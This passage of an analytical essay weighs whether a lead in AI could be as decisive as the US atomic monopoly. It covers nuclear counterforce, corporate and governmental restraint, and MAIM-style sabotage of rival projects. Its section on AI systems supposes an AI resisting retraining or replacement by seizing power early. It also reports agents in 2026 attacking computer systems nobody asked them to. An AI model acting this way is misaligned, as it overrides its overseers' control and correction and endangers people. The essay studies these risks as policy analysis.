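The fairest period for the test is therefore short, from the summer of 1949 to June 1950. The United States then had far more bombs than in earlier years, the Soviet Union had almost none, and there was no war in Korea. Nitze's team considered a preventive war in this period and rejected it. This is good evidence that something other than a shortage of bombs held the government back. It does not show how much of that restraint came from American reluctance and how much from the Soviet army, which could still have occupied western Europe.

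The refusal to issue an ultimatum is slightly more informative, because a successful threat is less destructive than a war. Nitze's team treated the refusal as a fact about their country that needed no military explanation. But elsewhere in the paper they warned that bluffing was dangerous, so they may simply have thought that Stalin would not give way.

A better test would have needed a year when the United States had plenty of bombs, western Europe was safe from invasion and the Soviet Union could not retaliate. There was no such year, because by the time the United States had large numbers of troops in Germany, the Soviet Union was already acquiring the means to bomb American cities.

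## Whether a lead in AI would be more decisive than the atomic monopoly

The United States lost its monopoly before it had both a large stockpile and an army able to defend western Europe. Some people who expect superintelligence soon think the leader in AI would not lose its advantage too soon, because its AI would help it build better AI and extend its lead. They think a lead of a few months might be decisive. Others reply that a rival a few months behind would still have capable AI, and that China and Russia, unlike the Soviet Union of the 1940s, already have large nuclear forces.

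### The case for a lead of months

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case that a lead in AI would be decisive in "The Free World Must Prevail", a section of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He imagined billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones, fitting a century of military progress into less than a decade. His main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 or 30 years more advanced and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks.

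Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. If AI improves itself very quickly, a lead of a few months might be enough, because AI could go from roughly human ability to much greater ability in that time. He expects the advantage to hold even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors would find submarines, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. The Gulf War is not evidence that a lead would hold against nuclear weapons, since Iraq had none.

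Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this view the dominance doctrine and set out its steps. Eventually AI systems do most AI research, so progress no longer depends on the number of human experts. The first developer to reach this point speeds up before its rivals do, and a small lead becomes too large to close. The leader then uses its AI to design new weapons, and stops all other AI programmes by force or the threat of force. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* supports the first part of this argument by pointing out that chip production and algorithms could still improve by many orders of magnitude, so AI could advance a long way before reaching those limits. The doctrine also assumes that the leader can control what it builds, which many researchers doubt.

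### One doubling or twelve

The value of a lead of months depends on how fast AI is improving. The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do them. Amadori and colleagues cite METR's finding that this length doubled about every seven months. More recent estimates are shorter. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put the doubling time at a little over four months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, counting only tasks that systems complete 80 per cent of the time.

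Suppose the length of the tasks AI systems can do doubles every four months. The leader's systems can then do tasks twice as long as those of a rival four months behind. The Soviet Union was roughly four years behind the United States, and a rival that far behind in AI would be twelve doublings behind, a factor of 4,096. If the rate stays the same, a rival that stays four months behind will always be one doubling behind.

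The dominance doctrine therefore depends on the rate of progress rising. Suppose the leader's AI takes over the research and capability begins to double every month. The rival reaches the same point four months later. By then the leader's capability has doubled four more times, making it 16 times as capable as the rival, although the gap in time is still four months. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, the gap in capability keeps growing.

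Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any single step forward would be decisive. They suggest that a country might need to be at level 30 while its rival is at level 15. If each level were one doubling of capability, that would be a five-year lead with capability doubling every four months, but only a 15-week lead with it doubling every week. They also cite work suggesting that returns to more computing power and data are diminishing, which makes it harder to push forward than to catch up. Better algorithms might avoid this problem, but nobody yet knows whether the gains from them would diminish too.

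A doubling on a benchmark is also not a doubling of power. METR's benchmark measures which tasks from a particular collection a system can finish, which has no direct connection to how many satellites a country can launch or how many enemy submarines it can find. The American stockpile grew from 13 bombs in the summer of 1947 to 170 in the summer of 1949, nearly four doublings, and the United States still could not have kept the Soviet army out of western Europe. The benchmark could also understate a gain in power, because one doubling might matter enormously if it allowed AI systems to do research without human help, or to break into a military network that had kept out every weaker system.

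### Four differences from the 1940s

| | Atomic monopoly | Lead in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of the weapon | 13 bombs after two years | As many copies as the available chips can run, but the weapons they design still need factories |
| The threshold | An explosion that instruments could detect | No agreed test, and perhaps no single moment |
| How a rival catches up | Spies supplied a design, but the Soviet Union had to make its own plutonium | A thief could take the finished system, but would need chips to run it |
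| The rival's nuclear weapons | None until August 1949 | Large forces in China and Russia, designed to survive a first strike |

The leader in AI benefits from being able to copy its systems cheaply. Its rival benefits because AI is easier to steal than the atomic bomb was, and because the rival has nuclear weapons. A threshold that is hard to see could help either side.

### Copying software and building weapons

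People who worry about AI have argued online about whether the atomic lead was decisive. Some think that four years was enough, that two would not have been, and that the United States chose not to press its advantage. Others answer that it had little advantage to press, because it had too few bombs and only slow bombers. One participant thought the advantage was real but that nobody at the time could have known it was decisive. Another argued that a four-year lead in fighters, tanks or code-breaking would also have decided the Second World War. If that is right, a four-year lead in any important military technology is very large, and the bomb is less special than it seems.

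Some sceptics in this argument do not find the comparison reassuring. The United States took almost four years to get from the Trinity test to a mass-produced bomb, whereas a company that has trained a model can immediately copy it onto as many suitable chips as it can get. Someone who thinks the atomic monopoly failed because there were too few bombs could therefore expect a monopoly on superintelligence to succeed.

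But most of the advantages that Aschenbrenner describes are physical. A million copies of an AI engineer could design a new drone in a week, but the country would still have to build the drones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research on earlier technologies which suggests that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and they note that robotics has improved comparatively slowly. The country would then be short of the weapons AI designs rather than of AI itself. Aschenbrenner answers that AI would also solve robotics, and that robot factories would then multiply. This may be true, but the first factories would take time to build, and a rival only months behind could catch up in that time.

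Cyber-attack is the main exception because it needs no factory. In an interview with Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in November 2025, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace were sceptical about most ways of defeating a nuclear power with AI. They think an attack on the networks connecting leaders to their weapons may be the most plausible. AI can do little to a bunker 700 metres underground, but it might be able to cut the bunker's communications.

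### A threshold that nobody may see

The American government learned from radioactive dust that its monopoly was over. The Modern War Institute expects no similar signal for superintelligence. It thinks that neither side's intelligence gathering will be good enough to tell when the other has crossed the threshold, and that people may accept only gradually that anyone has. Most forecasters expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual work, to come before superintelligence. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, the RAND researchers Mitre and Predd describe even that earlier threshold as "unknown, potentially unknowable".

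A leader in AI might therefore not know that it had a decisive advantage, or how long the advantage would last. In 1945 the American government knew that it had the bomb and correctly believed that nobody else did. A government that was unsure whether its rival was two months or two years behind would find it much harder to plan an ultimatum.

On the other hand, the rival might not know that it was in danger. Winter-Levy pointed out to Rodriguez that a country could use AI to get far more out of the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects, and nobody outside would see any change. This may also be quicker than filling the ocean with sensors or the sky with interceptors, which a rival would notice and have time to respond to.

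### How a rival catches up

Spies could give the Soviet Union a bomb design but not the plutonium. But an AI model's abilities are in its weights, the numbers set during training, so a spy who copies them has the finished product. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal their algorithms or weights, and that without better security the United States would give up its lead entirely. His claim that a lead could be decisive therefore depends on the leader keeping its secrets.

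In 2025 it was still difficult to protect AI models from theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which only the highest level would stop a top-priority operation by a capable state. People who study the question generally put AI companies at level two or three, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a few months of quick fixes are very unlikely to get them to level four or five. A rival can also imitate a model without breaking in, by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers, a method known as distillation.

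The history of the bomb gives some support to the view that secrets leak. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes that even with security as strict as at Los Alamos, the main ideas would get out and rival teams would stay close behind. Ord was arguing against leaving safety research until the last moment, but if he is right, the leading team would also have little time to turn its lead into dominance.

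A country that stole a model would still need chips to run it. With a tenth of the leader's computing power, it could run only about a tenth as many copies, and would do its own AI research more slowly. According to Hatz, several proposals for governing AI therefore treat advanced chips like the uranium and plutonium in a bomb, as a scarce physical ingredient that governments can control. The American attempt to buy up the world's uranium is a discouraging precedent, because Stalin made do with much poorer ore at greater expense. Aschenbrenner thought China could likewise make up for worse chips by spending more. In 2024 he estimated that its best AI chip gave between a third and half as much performance per dollar as an equivalent American one. He also noted that China had added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States had in total. However, he did not know how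 many AI chips China could make, which matters more than their price.

So far, leads in AI have generally been short. OpenAI seemed far ahead of Google when it released ChatGPT in late 2022, but by Aschenbrenner's account Google was competing strongly a year and a half later. The Chinese company DeepSeek later surprised many Americans by producing very capable models cheaply. In a pitch quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" in later generations. By the autumn of 2026 no single company was far ahead of the others. The forecast could still prove right, because it was about a group of leading companies and about models that mostly do not exist yet.

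The record is also only weak evidence against the dominance doctrine as a whole, because these leads all come from a period when people directed most AI research. The doctrine is about what happens when they no longer do. If AI takes over the research, leads could start to grow even though they never have before.

### A rival that can retaliate

During the monopoly the Soviet Union could have hit back only at America's allies, but China and Russia today could destroy American cities. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale therefore says that a leader in AI would have a decisive strategic advantage over nuclear powers only if it could disable all other states' arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

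Lalwani and Winter-Levy describe three ways the leader in AI could try to prevent nuclear retaliation. It could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival fired any, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down whatever the rival launched. They doubt that AI would make any of these reliable enough. Submarines are especially hard to find because radar barely penetrates seawater, the ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

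A disarming strike also has to be much more thorough than the bombing campaigns American planners considered in the 1940s. When the planners assumed that 48 per cent of their bombs would work, they could still expect to destroy about half of their targets. But a disarming strike fails even if it destroys 95 per cent of an enemy's nuclear weapons. China, which has about 600 warheads, would still have 30 left.

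An attacker's chance of destroying every target falls quickly as the number of targets rises. If a country has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one, the attacker will sink all ten only 60 per cent of the time, assuming the chances are independent. With a 99 per cent chance for each, the figure rises to 90 per cent, which still leaves a one-in-ten risk of losing many cities. In reality the chances would not be independent, because a new method of detection might reveal every submarine at once, or a single unexpected countermeasure might hide them all.

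The attacker could not find out in advance which of these would happen, because nobody can rehearse a first strike against the real target. The political scientist James Fearon likewise argues, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), that AGI will provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence. The task is too complex, and the defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep its systems off networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. Many of these measures are cheap and need no advanced AI. Winter-Levy suggested to Rodriguez that making mobile launchers drive faster would help, since it widens the area that the attacker has to search.

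The most recent detailed reply is Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). He accepts that a disarming strike is not feasible today but thinks the obstacle is cost rather than physics. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and a large enough fleet of them could watch all the oceans. Underwater drones could then follow each submarine, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could shoot down the missiles that survived the strike. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making this equipment by a factor of ten. A country without comparable AI would have to pay the old prices to keep up.

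His own figures suggest that this would be hard to achieve. At two American launch companies, manufacturing and operations account for 31 to 51 per cent of spending, and the rest goes on research, development and administration. If AI did all of that other work for nothing, total costs would fall by between a half and about two-thirds. A tenfold fall would also require large savings in manufacturing and in the price of parts. Pimpale expects such savings, and points out that an instrument that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000, though its components cost a few thousand.

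Even a tenfold fall in the price of interceptors might not be enough to make missile defence worthwhile. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so a tenfold fall would only make their prices equal. The defence becomes clearly worthwhile when the interceptor's price drops a hundredfold, to $100,000. A leader with a much larger economy could perhaps afford to match its rival dollar for dollar, especially if it had already destroyed most of the rival's missiles on the ground.

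It would also need many interceptors for each missile, because interceptors in orbit are constantly moving and most are in the wrong place when a missile takes off. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the United States would need more than 1,600 to be sure of stopping a single North Korean Hwasong-18, and many times that for a faster modern missile. At that rate, 40,000 interceptors could stop at most 25 Hwasong-18s fired together from one area. The rival could also smuggle a bomb in or send it by sea.

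*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between the two sides, arguing that nuclear weapons mainly buy time, which helps a country only if it can use that time. China probably could, because it has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces while the United States was still unsure of success. Russia has many more warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI, so its other sources of power might weaken until its government collapsed, as the Soviet Union's did. Smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to disarm or pressure. On this view, the leader may never need to attack. It could ask for a series of small concessions, none worth fighting a nuclear war over, although it could easily misjudge which demand would be one too many.

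Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that, in general, the question is whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than the threatened country adapts. If it does, even for a short time, the leader has a window in which it could strike. Winter-Levy thinks such windows are possible but that armed forces would be slow to use them, since they would have to test the new systems, change their plans and prepare thousands of steps without alarming the other side.

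Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long the leader would need to stay ahead. Aschenbrenner's lead of a few months could be decisive only through something quick, such as a cyber-attack or an unforeseen discovery. Pimpale's satellites, drones and interceptors would take years to build. The Trump administration estimated that Golden Dome, its planned missile defence, would take three years, which *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers optimistic. During that time, a rival could watch the interceptors going up and could steal the leader's models, build more missiles or sabotage the project.

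## Whether a government, a company or an AI system would hold back

A leader in AI whose advantage might last only a few months would have to decide quickly whether to use it. In chapter 5 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the American monopoly as an example of people holding back. He argued that an AI system in the same position might not hold back, because it could lack what usually restrains human organisations.

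### Bostrom's five restraints

Bostrom listed five reasons an organisation might hold back. It may have a limited appetite for power, so that beyond some point more of it adds little. It may settle for a good result instead of aiming for the best possible one, or refuse to do certain things. It may be unsure what would happen. Its members may fail to work together. And the drawbacks of a takeover may be too great. A blogger's chapter summary, also called *Superintelligence* (2020), quotes the list but wrongly presents it as things that would restrain a machine.

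Trying for domination can be treated as a bet, and limited appetite raises the chance of success needed to justify it. Suppose the holder of an advantage values complete domination at 100 and complete failure at 0. The bet makes sense only if the chance of success, in per cent, is higher than the value the holder puts on its present position. A country that values its present position at 80 needs more than an 80 per cent chance. An AI system that valued every extra factory as much as the last might put its present position at 1, and a 2 per cent chance would then be enough.

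A Dialogue Review article based on Bostrom's chapter gives two examples of human caution. People will not stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and states rarely risk all their territory to gain a tenth more. Only the first example shows caution, because risking 100 units of territory to gain 10 is a bad bet even for a state with no aversion to risk, unless its chance of success is above about 91 per cent. An AI system would therefore gamble only if it wanted far more than it already had or had little to lose, not just because it was a machine.

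Limited appetite describes the United States of the 1940s well, since the country was broadly satisfied with its position. The norm against preventive war is an example of Bostrom's second restraint, though it applied only to starting a war.

American planners were also unsure what an atomic attack would achieve. But uncertainty does not always restrain people, and according to Debs and Monteiro's theory it can even lead a government to attack.

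The fourth restraint fits the American case worst. Bostrom had conspiracies in mind, and wrote in *Superintelligence* that people about to seize power must fear "being overthrown by some smaller coalition of insiders". Truman had no such fear. His officials disagreed openly, and he settled the argument over custody of the bombs in a meeting. The need for cooperation mattered more, because many people whose help an attack required, including the British government, could refuse.

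The harm expected from a war best explains why the United States held back, but this explanation raises a problem for Bostrom's use of the example. According to the blogger's summary, the United States had a decisive strategic advantage and declined to use it because the moral, economic, political and human harm would have been too great. The Soviet army would have inflicted some of that harm, such as the loss of western Europe, so it reflects limits on American power rather than American restraint. If the United States had been sure of winning easily, only the objection to killing millions of people would have remained.

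Hoffman's *Paths to singleton* adds that the most valuable resource in a conquered country is often its people, and that enslaving them destroys much of that value. An AI system could avoid this loss by using copies of itself to run the captured factories and data centres, perhaps as efficiently as their former owners had.

### A government that could win without killing anyone

Most of the restraints on Truman still apply to an American president. Voters can remove him, only Congress can declare war, and allies can refuse to help. But AI has no equivalent of the custody law, which kept the bombs with a civilian agency in 1948, and private companies own the leading AI systems. The norm against preventive war was also much weaker by 2003.

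Several of these restraints apply only to war. Dialogue Review imagines a state that could disarm every other country "at the click of a switch", without deaths or damage. Congress might never vote on such an operation, because it could be over before anybody recognised it as an act of war. Kennan thought the American system was too slow and too open for a preventive war, but presidents have long been able to order covert operations, and disarming other countries this way would be a very large one.

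A bloodless method would probably remove the main moral objection to an early war, which was the deaths it would cause. Truman recoiled from killing women and children on purpose, and a president with a bloodless option would not have to do that. The method would make less difference to the calculation used earlier to test Russell's argument. With the invented figures used there, an early war that killed nobody would lower the break-even chance of a later war only from 12.5 to 10 per cent. Deaths in the early war would be the main part of that calculation only if the Soviet army overran western Europe.

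He could still object to ruling other countries without their consent, but he would hear respectable arguments for it. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* lists disasters that a single world authority might prevent, including an arms race and a state using a decisive technological lead to harm the rest of humanity. A government could tell itself that it was preventing such harm by taking control first. This is close to Russell's case for world government, without the war that made most people reject it.

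Dialogue Review suggests that the public might not mind either, since people seem comfortable with digital monopolies. But using the same search engine as everyone else does not mean agreeing to live under a foreign government.

The method would also have to be reliable. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of failing, and that failure means a nuclear war in which 100 million people die. The expected toll is 5 million, nearly twice the Harmon committee's upper estimate of 2.7 million deaths from the opening attack on Soviet cities. Even so, an adviser could truthfully tell the president that probably nobody would die. That assurance, which Truman's advisers could never have given him about an atomic attack, might make the order much easier to give.

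Fewer people might also be able to refuse it. An atomic attack in 1948 needed commissioners, assembly teams and bomber crews. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote about the dangers of powerful AI in a January 2026 essay. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his main worry about autonomous weapons was that too few people would have "fingers on the button". His central demand was that democracies not use AI in ways that make them more like their autocratic enemies. Yet he also supported using it to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", which is a bloodless method on a smaller scale.

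The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, a report on another essay from June, describes the state as both a legitimate protector and a possible instrument of tyranny. Anthropic nevertheless argues that democracies, not authoritarian governments, must lead in AI. This argument relies partly on the character of whoever holds the advantage, and the atomic monopoly is weak evidence for relying on that.

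Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's later call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Trump was talking about the race and did not say what the winner should do.

### A company, which has no voters

A company is in a weaker position than a government because it has no army, and the state can seize its computers and arrest its directors. To dominate anyone, a company would need the state's help or an advantage the state had not noticed. But fewer outsiders have a say in a company's decisions than in a government's.

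| Restraint on Truman's government | Nearest equivalent for an AI company |
|---|---|
| Elections | Directors and shareholders who can replace the chief executive |
| Civilian custody of the bombs | None: the company keeps its own models |
| Congress's power to declare war | No public vote before the company uses a new model internally |
| Officials and crews who could refuse | Engineers who can refuse, resign or talk to the press, though AI does a growing share of their work |
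| British control of airfields | Suppliers of chips, electricity and data centres |

Companies have tried to fill some of these gaps with promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* outlines, requires more safeguards as models reach set levels of capability and risk. The company had also promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company weakened that promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

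This rule is understandable, because a company that pauses in a close race may hand the lead to a less careful one. The National Security Council objected to one-sided limits on the bomb for a similar reason. But if every company adopted the rule, none would pause while the race was close. Only a company that was well ahead would have to stop, and it would have the most to gain from carrying on.

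In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei wrote that AI was starting to speed up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving agents might be able to take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access, like an employee's, to check whether each company kept its safety promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

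Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI promised to match it. But according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also insisted that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States, so the size of the American lead still mattered.

Outlook India reports that Elon Musk, who also supported the plan, thought research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. This might prevent a good deal of misuse, but it would also give each company a small monopoly, as the only user of its best system.

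On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Trump called the approach "self-policing". Each company is to monitor its models, set up a team to check the monitoring, bring in an external auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no single method of testing.

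In early December the companies agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Auditing is a much weaker check than the custody law of 1946, which kept the military from holding the bombs themselves. An auditor can tell the board that something is wrong, but the model stays on the company's computers.

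Amodei now agrees that promises are not enough. On 30 November he proposed a law under which regulators could block the training, release or internal use of a dangerous model. His reason, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, is that a single company that failed to comply could endanger the public. The law would also make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. Anthropic had meanwhile postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day waiting period. Amodei described these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

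The short wait annoyed people who want AI development to stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models will come before AI reaches the level that worries him. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks at most, and less if the company kept working with its older models. Under the proposed law, the six waits would total 12 to 18 months.

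Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the price rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading proves little, but a slower race may benefit the company that is ahead. Karpf (2026) raised this objection in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and doubted that the industry should regulate itself.

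The embedded evaluators may be the most useful of these measures, because a company that meant to seize power would need secrecy. But the blogger thezvi complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have so far not given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators who cannot see everything would be much less likely to notice a plan that the company was hiding.

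Nearly all of these commitments are about how fast and how safely a company builds AI, whereas Truman had to decide what to do with a weapon that already worked. A company could pass every audit, observe every waiting period, and then use a very powerful system that worked as intended to dominate its competitors or help its government dominate other countries. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. If the ban worked, nobody would have such an advantage. But it would have to be enforced abroad, which was also the hardest part of Russell's plan.

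### An AI system, whose restraint people would have to build

An AI system has no voters, allies or memory of Hiroshima, so its restraint would have to come from training, which shapes what it tries to do, and from oversight, which limits what it can do. In 1948, Truman's aversion to the bomb served the first purpose and Lilienthal's custody of it served the second.

Optimists think training could do more than Bostrom expected. Developers train a system on an enormous amount of human writing and then on examples of how people want it to behave, so its aims are not chosen at random from all the possible ones. It may pick up the human reluctance to kill and dominate along with human language. Some people who work on the problem expect a well-trained superintelligence to look for peaceful settlements that satisfy as many people as possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026)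 says he thinks the risk of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

thezvi answers that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and does not explain how Anthropic would find out that it was wrong. Human writing is also a mixed inheritance. It includes Stimson's contempt for preventive war, but also Burnham's plan for an empire and Groves's remark about destroying other countries' atomic plants. Training has to strengthen the first kind of attitude and weaken the second, and the developers have to be able to tell whether it has.

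Developers can test whether an AI system would hold back only up to a point. Suppose a system respects its limits in all of 10,000 independent tests. By a standard statistical rule, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. If copies of the system then faced a million similar choices, as many as 300 might go wrong. Most such failures would be small, and people could correct them. But the tests could not include a real chance to take over the world, because offering one would risk the disaster developers were testing for.

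Giving the system limited ambitions would offer less protection than it seems to. Suppose it wants so little that it values its present position at 99 on the earlier scale. It would still try for domination if it was more than 99 per cent sure of success, since control would make its modest aim slightly more secure. Nobody could have been that sure of success in a war with Stalin, so limited ambitions and uncertainty together restrained the Americans. A superintelligence might be far more certain. A firm rule against seizing power would be safer, provided that the system kept to it even when breaking it seemed harmless or kind.

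Internal disagreement may not help much either. In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and there were less serious cases at other companies, including Anthropic. Amodei wrote that the OpenAI agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". Nobody has reported that the agents were trying to rule the world, but their behavior is discouraging for developers who hope that copies of a model will restrain one another, as Truman's officials restrained his generals. Copies of the same model are likely to have the same faults, so different models, or people, would be better at restraining it.

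Oversight, like the custody law, does not depend on good intentions. Developers can limit which networks an AI system can reach, keep its weights where it cannot copy them, and require a person to approve dangerous actions. Competition gives developers a reason to skip these measures, since a system that has to wait for approval works more slowly.

Weak oversight could also give an AI system a motive to act early. If it had aims of its own and expected its developers to retrain or replace it, its chances of achieving those aims would shrink as it waited, as the American lead did after 1949. Developers could remove this motive by training the system to accept correction and replacement, so that it had no more reason to resist its successor than Truman would have had for refusing to leave office after losing an election.

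## How rivals would respond to an AI leader they fear

In August 1945 Stalin faced a weapon that already worked. He could copy it and refuse to look frightened, but he was too late to stop the Americans from building it. A government that fears an AI leader might see the danger earlier, while the leader is still building data centres and training models, and try to wreck the project before the lead becomes decisive. The country that is behind may therefore have to decide whether to start a preventive war, a decision that fell to the United States, as the leader, in the 1940s.

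### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the best-known account of what a rival would do, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other even if the other struck first.

If the United States tries to build superintelligence, it could lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps be able to dictate to everyone else. Both outcomes threaten China's survival, so China has a reason to stop the project however competent it thinks the Americans are. Hendrycks and colleagues think China would also have the means to do so, which they rank from mild to severe.

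| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading AI developers' messages and breaking into their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting a model during training, or making its chips fail more often |
| Open cyber-attack | Deleting code, or disabling a data centre's power or cooling |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or the power plants that supply them |
| Wider conflict | Attacking many data centres, or threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI |

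The leader could bury its data centres to protect them. They estimate that construction would then take three to five times as long and the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in. A government that understood this would expect any attempt at domination to fail, and so would not try. They think the superpowers are already in this position, even without a treaty.

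They do want governments to make the standoff safer. Each side should explain which acts would bring which response, so that nobody mistakes a cyber-attack for the start of a war. Data centres should be far from cities. Inspectors, perhaps AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules, could distinguish dangerous projects from everyday services. Governments should also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972. The standoff is meant to give governments time to develop better verification, not to last for decades.

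MAIM is less like mutual assured destruction than its name suggests. A state with a nuclear deterrent threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to destroy a rival's project before the project can do any harm. That is closer to the preventive war proposed in the 1940s, usually with milder weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Russell as a precedent, but they say he proposed preventive nuclear strikes. In public, he proposed a threat that he hoped would make war unnecessary. They also note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

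The threat would also come late, because several companies say they are already trying to build superintelligence. Using a threat to make them stop would be compellence, which is generally harder than deterrence.

### Would sabotage work?

A rival first has to know when to act. Superintelligence may have no clear threshold, so the rival would have to measure the gap between its own AI and the leader's. IAPS thinks China is unlikely to lose its power if its AI always stays nearly as good as America's. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong. Two governments could therefore disagree about whether the same project was dangerous.

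Rivals might also have little time to decide. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that automated research could fit ten years of AI progress into one. In 1949 the American government took about three and a half weeks to detect, confirm and announce the Soviet test. In that time, an AI leader advancing at ten times the present rate would make about eight months' worth of progress at today's pace. A rival that waited for good evidence could easily act too late, but one that acted on weak evidence might attack a harmless project.

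Sabotage may also only delay the leader, who could restore a damaged model from a backup and rebuild a data centre, as Soviet physicists could have started again after an American air raid. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyber-attacks would stop a rival's programme, and report that specialists disagree.

Secrecy creates another difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in sabotage being hard to distinguish from the ordinary problems that training runs often have. But if a project fails for no obvious reason, its owners don't learn to expect an attack. MAIM can deter the leader only if the leader knows that its rivals are able and willing to wreck its work. But a government that revealed how it could get into the leader's computers would probably lose that access.

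If quiet methods failed, a rival's next step would be to attack data centres openly, and the most likely targets belong to nuclear powers. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think a government might judge, perhaps wrongly, that it could keep a small attack from growing into a large war. Rendall and colleagues also worry about Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race would make any crisis there more dangerous.

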